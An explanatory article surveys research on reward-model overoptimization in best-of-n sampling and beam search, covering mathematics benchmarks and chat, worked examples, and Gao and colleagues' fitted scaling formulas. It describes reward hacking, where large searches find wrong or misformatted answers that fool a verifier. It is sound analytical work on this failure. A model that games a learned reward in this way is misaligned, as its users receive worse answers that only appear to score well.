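# Why best-of-n sampling and search with learned reward models first improve results and then worsen them

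## What are best-of-n sampling and search with a reward model?

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better output from a language model without retraining it. The language model, called the policy, writes n independent answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model to predict how good or how correct an answer is, and papers on mathematics often call it a verifier. Search methods such as beam search apply the same kind of score to unfinished answers and continue only the highest-scoring ones.

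Early results were strong. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then used a reward model to choose among its answers. People preferred the chosen answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics.

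However, the reward model's score is only a proxy for true quality, meaning whether an answer is correct or whether people actually prefer it. A larger n gives the policy more chances to produce a good answer, but also more chances to produce a bad one that scores well. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall once they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. The turnover point is the n at which true quality peaks. Overoptimization, which many recent papers call reward hacking, is pushing the proxy score so far that true quality declines.

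### Training a reward model

A short example problem from Cobbe and colleagues' paper can illustrate every method. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? Jeff gets four of five equal shares of 20 dollars, so the answer is 80 dollars.

For chat, where most prompts have no single right answer, developers train the reward model on pairwise preferences. An annotator might see two explanations of why Jeff gets 80 dollars and pick the clearer one. The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the annotator picks A is

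P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula gives a response a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

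Mathematics allows a simpler label, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. Such a verifier is called an outcome reward model. Some of the training labels are wrong. If the known answer is 80, a solution that computes 100 − 4 × 5 = 80 is marked correct even if that calculation has nothing to do with the problem.

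A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution instead. Human annotators can provide its training data by marking each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes an automatic method: the policy finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of these continuations that reach the correct answer. If 14 of 16 continuations from "the money makes five equal shares" reach the answer 80, that step gets 0.875. The two kinds of label differ slightly in meaning, since a step can be correct even if few continuations from it reach the correct answer.

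Comparing whole solutions requires reducing each one's step scores to a single number, and papers do this differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the step scores, *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages them, and *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) takes the lowest. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use the score of the last step, which worked best among the options they tried. The rule can change which solution is selected. For example, if one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and another has 0.7 at every step, the lowest-score rule selects the second, while the other three rules select the first.

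Some newer reward models generate their verdicts as text. The models in *ScalePRM* (2025) output either a yes or no on the final answer or a judgment on each step. One version also generates a rationale before each judgment.

### Three ways to select an answer

Suppose the policy produces the five solutions below, and a reward model gives them these scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer | Proxy score |
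|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five equal shares of 20 dollars, four for Jeff | 80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | x + 4x = 100, so x = 20 and 4x = 80 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Brad gets a quarter, 25 dollars; Jeff gets the rest | 75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | The same mistake in other words | 75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | The same mistake again | 75 | 0.20 |

Majority voting does not use the scores and returns the most common final answer, here 75, which is wrong. Best-of-n returns the answer of the highest-scoring sample, here 80. Weighted best-of-n, also known as weighted majority voting, adds the scores of samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The scores for the answer 80 total 1.30 and those for 75 total 0.75, so this rule also returns 80.

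Now the policy draws a sixth sample, which starts from the false premise that Brad gets 100 dollars, concludes that Jeff gets 400, and receives a score of 0.90. Best-of-n switches from the correct answer to 400. Weighted best-of-n stays with 80, because its total score of 1.30 still exceeds 0.90, and majority voting stays with 75. On this same problem, the solution that Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier actually ranked highest made the same mistake and ended in 400.

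Weighted best-of-n is less vulnerable than plain best-of-n to a single sample that the reward model misjudges, but it doesn't prevent errors when many samples share a mistake that the reward model scores highly. It also requires a task where different samples can reach the same final answer. Two chat replies are almost never identical, so studies of chat generally use plain best-of-n.

### Beam search

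Beam search uses a PRM while the solutions are still incomplete. In the version of Snell and colleagues, a round has two settings, the number of candidates N and the beam width M. With N = 4 and M = 2, the policy might write these four first steps:

- "The money makes five equal shares" (score 0.8)
- "Let x be Brad's amount" (0.7)
- "100 divided by 4 is 25" (0.4)
- "Brad gets 100 dollars" (0.2)

The algorithm keeps only the N/M = 2 best partial solutions. The policy then writes M = 2 different next steps for each, which brings the total back to four. The PRM scores the new steps and the next round begins. The search stops when the solutions are complete or after a fixed number of rounds, which was 40 in Snell and colleagues' experiments. Weighted best-of-n then picks the final answer from the N candidates. Lookahead search is a variant that extends each solution by a few more steps before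 it scores the current step.

Beam search therefore uses the reward model's scores many times while building a solution, whereas best-of-n uses them only at the end. This saves work when the scores are accurate, because the policy does not finish solutions that began badly. But errors also do more harm. If the PRM had scored the two bad first steps above the two sound ones, the search would have discarded both sound beginnings in the first round, and no later round could have recovered them.

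### Coverage and selected accuracy

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the n samples is correct, whether or not the selection rule picks it. It cannot fall as n grows, because adding a sample never removes a correct one. Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the rule returns a correct answer. It equals coverage multiplied by the rule's success rate on problems that have a correct sample, and that success rate can fall as wrong candidates accumulate.

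The six samples above are enough to show both quantities. To estimate a whole curve over n, researchers draw one large pool of scored answers per problem and calculate, for each n up to the size of the pool, the average result over all possible subsets of n answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit an estimator of this kind to Nakano and colleagues. For the pool of six it gives:

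| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 33% | 60% | 80% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of best-of-n | 33% | 47% | 45% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

With two samples, 7 of the 15 possible pairs contain a correct solution without the misleading 400, so best-of-n is right 47% of the time. With five samples, only one of the six possible subsets excludes the 400. Accuracy peaks at n = 2, while coverage keeps rising to 100%.

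The gap between coverage and selected accuracy can be very large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems generally harder than Cobbe and colleagues'. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Among majority voting, best-of-n and weighted best-of-n, the largest improvement in selected accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The policy solved nearly every problem at least once, but the selection rules chose wrong answers for more than half of them.

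Selected accuracy equals coverage when a program can reliably check answers, as a proof checker does for formal mathematics. Drawing more samples then cannot lower accuracy.

### Distance from the policy

Studies of mathematics usually plot results against n. Studies of chat often plot them against the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. For each selected answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under best-of-n and its probability under the policy; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. The usual formula for best-of-n is

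KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the natural logarithm. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

The formula follows from the ranking alone. Let u be an answer's position among all the answers the policy could give, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The position of the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n, because the average of log u is −1/n.

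Distance grows slowly because of the logarithm. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt and reached a distance of only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and is not exact in general. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, for every n, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for very short ones.

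### Fall, plateau and falling behind

Three different patterns appear in this literature, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

In an absolute fall, a method's true quality is lower at a large n than at a smaller n. The table for the six samples is an example. Sometimes the best n is 1, so selection does harm from the second sample on. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) report such cases separately from curves that rise before they fall. They also count a downturn only when the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the end of the curve lies wholly above zero. This matters because random variation can make a flat curve appear to have a peak.

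In a plateau, quality stops rising but does not fall. Brown and colleagues' selection results nearly plateau. Voting rules should plateau too. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting and weighted voting converges to a fixed limit as n grows, and that the remaining difference shrinks exponentially. If the policy produces 75 more often than any other answer, majority voting will settle on 75 and stay there with more samples.

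A method can also fall behind another while it is still improving. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the coverage of beam search and plain repeated sampling on Cobbe and colleagues' benchmark. With one completed solution per problem, beam search with a PRM was more than 20 percentage points ahead. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. Its coverage rose throughout, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. The result shows that the search discards good solutions, but it is not evidence that more search made the results worse.

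The terminology can also be confusing, because "overoptimization" can refer to two of these patterns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, uses the word for cases where performance can "plateau or degrade". Later sections name the pattern that each study found.

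## Does accuracy in mathematics fall when more answers are sampled?

Accuracy falls in some experiments but levels off or keeps rising in others, even with thousands of answers per problem. The experiments use different policies, reward models and ways of marking answers, so comparing them takes some care.

### The fall after 400 solutions

Cobbe and colleagues reported an early case in 2021. Their benchmark, GSM8K, has 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of which they kept for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

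They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the training problems and stopped after two passes, because longer training made its solutions less varied. The verifier started as a copy of this fine-tuned model and trained for one pass on 100 of the model's labeled solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems. It later ranked solutions from the same model.

Cobbe and colleagues plotted the decline in test accuracy beyond 400 solutions per problem but did not state its size. They attribute the decline to larger searches eventually finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", a risk that they argue comes to outweigh the benefits of searching.

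Cobbe and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but the way they trained the verifier makes it plausible. Suppose the policy makes a particular mistake on a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The mistake would appear in about 10% of sets of 100 solutions, 33% of sets of 400, and 96% of sets of 3,200, the largest size they mention. The verifier's training data would include few examples of such a mistake, but a large search would usually find one.

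In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They inferred that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell solutions apart. Such heuristics can work well on typical solutions but fail on a rare one.

### Falls with general preference models

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy fell on three benchmarks when they sampled more answers. They drew up to 512 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and ranked them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant chat project. The reward model is designed to predict people's general preferences rather than to check mathematics.

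| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% (± 1.2) | 71.5% (± 0.3) |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% (± 0.3) | 8.5% (± 1.0) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% (± 1.0) | 1.7% (± 0.1) |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many outside mathematics. The margins are 95% confidence intervals from three repetitions, and the two intervals do not overlap on any benchmark. Picking the highest point of a noisy curve slightly overstates the peak, but this is unlikely to explain the eight-point drop on GSM8K.

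Accuracy on GSM8K fell with more than one reward model. Yu and colleagues also tried two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, released in 2025, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell with both, and the OpenAssistant model did better than either. However, all three reward models are small and predict general preferences.

Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to misformatted answers rather than wrong mathematics. The GSM8K prompt told the policy to end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but that some ignore this format, and they describe filtering out such responses as an advantage. This implies that a correct number in the wrong place could count as an error. They also found that the highest-scoring responses often ignored the format.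 Best-of-n would then choose more of these responses as n grew, and measured accuracy would fall even if the reasoning were sound.

The paper's examples also contain mistakes in reasoning. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Raymond therefore does 200 pounds and David does 100, so the difference between them, which the problem asks for, is 100. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and concluded that the difference was 50. It also left out the required final line. In another example, a loan of 100 dollars at 2% a month for three months should cost 6 dollars in interest. A highly scored response treated the rate as annual, made an arithmetic error, and arrived at 5 dollars. The fall in accuracy on GSM8K therefore probably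 reflects errors in both format and reasoning.

The other two results are weaker evidence about reasoning. A peak of 11.5% on MATH-500 is surprisingly low for a policy that reaches 79.3% on GSM8K. Brown and colleagues obtained about 41% on problems from MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger but older model. Yu and colleagues cite the difficulty of the problems. Strict marking may also have lowered the score, and so may the limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which could cut off long solutions before the final answer.

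Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only a few possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. Most of the responses selected at n = 512 probably failed because they did not give an answer in an accepted format. This is still a failure of the reward model, since a user who needs a particular format gets unusable output, but it is weak evidence about whether the reward model can recognize a correct argument.

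### Accuracy that levels off

Brown and colleagues (2024) got quite different results when selecting among samples. They used ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked highly for reasoning on a public leaderboard at the time, to score solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH. All three selection rules stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage continued to rise.

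Majority voting was bound to plateau, but best-of-n could in principle have found the rare correct solutions, because a solution only needs the highest score to be selected. Brown and colleagues checked whether these solutions contained valid reasoning that a reward model could identify. They read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the expected answer and judged the reasoning valid in 96. The reasoning was usually sound even on problems that the policy rarely solved, but the reward model did not reliably identify such solutions.

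Their test is too small to exclude a slight fall in accuracy. It used 128 problems from each benchmark, so each problem changes the score by about 0.8 percentage points. The largest gain they report on MATH between 100 and 10,000 samples is 0.91 points, or about one more problem solved. A gain or loss of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. A fall of eight points, like the one Yu and colleagues found on GSM8K, should have been visible.

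### Accuracy that keeps rising

The strongest evidence against a fall in accuracy comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a policy, a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model from GPT-4. They drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the set now known as MATH-500. Best-of-n with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems at n = 1,860. The PRM did better than both majority voting and the outcome reward model at every n, and its lead grew as n increased.

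Some of the correct solutions the PRM found were very rare. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The policy solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of the 1,860, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy declined slightly as n grew, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that it scores highly. The process reward model's accuracy did not decline. Both models ranked the same samples from the same policy on the same problems, so the difference must come from the reward models.

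The two reward models' training differed in more than one way. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had. The PRM learned from about 800,000 human judgments of single steps, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose most of the solutions to be labeled. In each of ten rounds, they sampled new solutions, ranked them with the current PRM, sent annotators the highest-scoring ones whose final answer was wrong, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. Only 13% of the solutions labeled in these rounds ended in a correct answer, compared with 85% in an earlier phase without this selection. In effect, they searched for solutions that the PRM overrated and trained it on them before the final test.

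Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of step labels from the effect of deliberately choosing solutions. They trained several small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Models trained with a label for each step were better at selecting from 500 solutions than models trained with one label per solution, whatever the amount of training data.

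The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with balls of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. There are ten ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, because Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him when he draws. One solution counted only five, giving a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM did not detect the error. Such errors were evidently too rare, or scored too low, to reverse the overall trend within 1,860 samples.

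### Tests with newer reward models

The two studies that found flat or rising results used models that are now old. Gui and colleagues ran a more recent test as part of a larger audit of reward models, described in a later section. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. They scored the answers with four general reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the fourth was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project.

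When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically supported decline. On MATH-500, accuracy with the largest Skywork model was highest at n = 256. With the Tulu model, it was highest at n = 64 and then fell by 0.5 points, which is well within what chance could produce.

Accuracy clearly fell in one test, where Gui and colleagues gave the reward models only the answer, without the question. On MATH-500, accuracy with the Tulu model peaked at n = 4 and then dropped 6.0 points by n = 256, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. When they put a fixed placeholder where the question had been and kept the usual chat layout, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, again within chance. The question was still missing, so the unfamiliar layout of the input in the first test may have mattered as much as the missing question.

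Reward models built for mathematics have also improved, but published results do not always show how accuracy changes as n grows. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 for several process reward models and six policies. With the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, accuracy ranges from 60.6% to 83.5% depending on the policy. Each figure is an average over five values of n between 8 and 128, so it would not show a fall within that range.

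### What separates falling results from flat ones

| Study | Reward model's training data | Largest n | Result of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | The policy's own solutions | 3,200 | Falls after 400 |
| Yu and colleagues | General preferences | 512 | Falls on all three benchmarks |
| Brown and colleagues | General preferences | 10,000 | Levels off near 100 |
| Lightman and colleagues, outcome model | The policy's own solutions | 1,860 | Slightly above majority voting; small fall on the easiest problems |
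| Lightman and colleagues, PRM | The policy's own solutions, mostly convincing wrong ones | 1,860 | Growing lead over majority voting |
| Gui and colleagues | General preferences | 256 | No supported fall with normal input |

Accuracy can fall even when the verifier is trained only on mathematics, as Cobbe and colleagues' was. Brown and colleagues' results show that a general preference model does not always cause a fall. The domain affects how well a reward model selects answers. Lightman and colleagues also tested their models, trained on MATH, on recent exams with 100 solutions per question. On problems from the AMC mathematics competitions, the outcome model was correct 49.1% of the time and majority voting 32.8%. On Advanced Placement calculus, the outcome model was correct 68.9% of the time and majority voting 80.0%. The PRM beat majority voting on both.

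The match between reward model and policy also matters, but it does not decide the outcome alone. Two of the studies used the Skywork model with 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy with this model fell when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, but the evidence did not establish a fall when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. The studies also differ in their prompts, largest n and statistical tests, so the policy may not be the only cause, but a turnover point measured with one policy may not hold for another. Accuracy still fell for Cobbe and colleagues, who had the closest possible match. Lightman and colleagues' PRM differs in that it was also trained on the policy's most misleading solutions.

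Gui and colleagues prove that no accuracy curve measured up to a finite n can rule out a fall at larger n. Cobbe and colleagues would have reported steady improvement if they had stopped at 256 samples, as Gui and colleagues did. Suppose a reward model is reliable except on the 1 in 100,000 answers it scores highest. This flaw can change accuracy at n = 256 by at most 0.26 percentage points, but at n = 100,000 best-of-n would choose one of those answers 63% of the time. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), it may be impossible in practice to know where the fall begins, especially for an individual prompt.

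## What curve does quality follow in chat tasks?

Measuring how chat quality changes with n takes a very large number of human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge instead. In their experiments, quality rose with n, peaked and then fell, and a formula with two coefficients described the curve.

### A reward model in place of human judges

The judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its score as true quality. The experiment had four steps:

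1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers kept 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
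4. They selected answers with a proxy and checked what the gold model gave those answers.

They then shifted the scores so that the policy's answers average 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above average.

The gold model can score far more answers than people could, so researchers can average out the noise and detect small differences. It also labels every pair consistently, so any disagreement between a proxy and the gold model must come from the proxy's limited size or training.

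The design assumes that a large reward model relates to a proxy roughly as human preferences do. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. But the two models may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real use. They also point out that labels can differ from what people want, and their experiment doesn't measure that difference.

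One of their examples used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt and a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

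The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge. Best-of-n returned that answer at n = 10 but had switched to a different one by n = 100. The gold model penalized the mistake about the tornado, but it scored the pothole above the sponge, and most people would probably disagree with that ranking. The scores for this one riddle also jump up and down as n grows, because the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

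### The fitted curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Multiplied out, the formula is α√KL − β·KL. The coefficient α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both depend on the size and training data of the proxy.

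The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β),

which is the peak. Putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α/(2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/(4β).

Best-of-n achieves three quarters of its maximum gain at half the peak's d, which corresponds to a quarter of the peak's KL divergence. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's d, where the selected answers are no better than single samples.

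Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on data up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is good evidence because they chose the formula before the new data existed. The test was still limited, since d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2 while n grew sixtyfold, and the prompts and models were of the same kinds as before. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT's question-answering task.

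### How a small change in the curve moves the best n

As an invented example, suppose two reward models both have α = 1, but one has β = 0.2 and the other β = 0.3. The first model's peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 1,400. The second model's peak is at d = 1.67, or 2.78 nats, where n is about 43.

| n | KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.3 |
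|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Raising β by half reduced the best n by a factor of about 33. The reason is that KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so n grows exponentially with KL divergence. Except at very small n, the best n is approximately

n = e^(1 + α²/(4β²)).

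A modest change in the reward model's errors can therefore move the turnover point by orders of magnitude. A user who tuned n to 1,400 on the first reward model and kept that value after switching to the second would lose about a quarter of the available gain.

The curve is also very flat near its peak. With β = 0.2, the gain stays within 0.03 of its maximum from n = 300 to n = 10,000, so a little noise can shift the apparent peak a long way. Sampling just 12 answers gives three quarters of the gain from sampling 1,400.

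### Why quality rises with the square root of KL divergence

Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the first term of the formula. Assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a selection method with a given KL divergence can improve average quality by at most

KL/t + tσ²/2.

This limit is tightest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). Even a perfect reward model can't exceed it. When σ = 1, α can be at most √2, or about 1.41, so the value of 1 in the worked example is about 71% of the maximum.

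Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive both terms without assuming a bell curve. They study exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. For small KL divergences, the gain is approximately

A√KL + B·KL,

where A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy score and true quality, times the standard deviation of true quality. An A of 1 on the scale above means a correlation of about 0.71. The coefficient B depends on whether answers with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average, with a correction for lopsided proxy scores. It plays the part of −β in the best-of-n formula.

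This result makes the fitted curve's shape less surprising near its start. It doesn't explain why the same two terms still work at 10 nats, because the approximation leaves out further terms that grow with distance. Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B shows that gains are starting to level off but does not by itself predict a fall. The evidence for the fall comes from Gao and colleagues' measurements.

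Aouad and colleagues recently repeated the earlier design with newer and larger models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n, then studied how this peak grew with the amount of training data. They did not test whether the gold score falls at the rate the older formula predicts.

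### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same reward model in a different way. Instead of selecting among finished answers, it changes the policy's parameters so that the policy writes higher-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this, and again found a rise followed by a fall. A different formula fitted better:

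R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The logarithm grows more slowly than d, so the decline is more gradual. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero. The formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either predicted new data less well or needed an extra coefficient.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while reinforcement learning's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In an older OpenAI study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to a KL divergence of 250, while the largest n they tried, 2,048, corresponds to only 6.6 nats.

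KL divergence works well for following one method along its own curve but not for comparing two methods, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning had applied nearly 40 times as much pressure to the reward model. Suppose that training makes a policy open every answer with a greeting that it previously used once in 1,000 answers, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 reaches, yet the substance of the answers is the same. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior considerably at a low KL divergence.

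The proxy score is a better common scale for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though they did not match exactly. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had found that human judges rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO similarly at the same average proxy score, although the PPO policy was further from the original.

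The exact formula for training methods remains uncertain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare these summaries with the ones in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, though the largest model showed little or no fall with one of the methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, had a similar error.

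### Do people see the same rise and fall?

The clearest early evidence from human judgments comes from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing each to a different degree against the same reward model. Human labelers then compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with stronger optimization, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

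Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with human judges, up to n = 2,048. They compared learned reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level, and it appears to have fallen much faster. The choice of proxy therefore affects the curve when people are the judges, but these results are weaker evidence that quality falls with learned reward models.

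Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) test best-of-n in chat more closely in *AlpacaFarm*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter policy and collected crowdworkers' preferences between its answers to 10,000 instructions. They then trained a reward model on these preferences, optimized against it with best-of-n and PPO, and had crowdworkers compare the resulting answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. With both methods, the human win rate rose at first and then fell as optimization got stronger. The best n was around 16, or only 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

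It is unclear how far quality fell in human judgments. Single answers won 44% of comparisons and best-of-n won about 51%, but one table in the paper reports the 51% for n = 1,024 and another reports it for n = 16. Human win rates are also an imperfect measure of quality, because the crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and best-of-16 raised the average length from 278 to 565 characters.

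Dubois and colleagues also replaced the crowdworkers with language models, which let them vary how consistent the labels were. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the win rate kept rising with n. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did, but its judgments were much more consistent. One person's judgment differed from the majority of other people's 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated judgments by GPT-4.

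They then reversed some of the simulated preferences at random before training the reward model. Quality did not fall when they reversed 17.5% of the labels, but it did when they reversed 25%. Noise in the training labels therefore accounted for most of the fall in their simulation.

This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, since their labels had no noise and quality still fell. Proxy size may explain the difference. Their proxies were all smaller than the gold model, some by a factor of 2,000, while the reward model in *AlpacaFarm* was as large as the policy. A small proxy can make serious errors even when trained on clean labels, and a larger one can learn errors from noisy labels. Real annotators are inconsistent, so quality as judged by people may peak earlier than it does in experiments with a perfectly consistent gold model.

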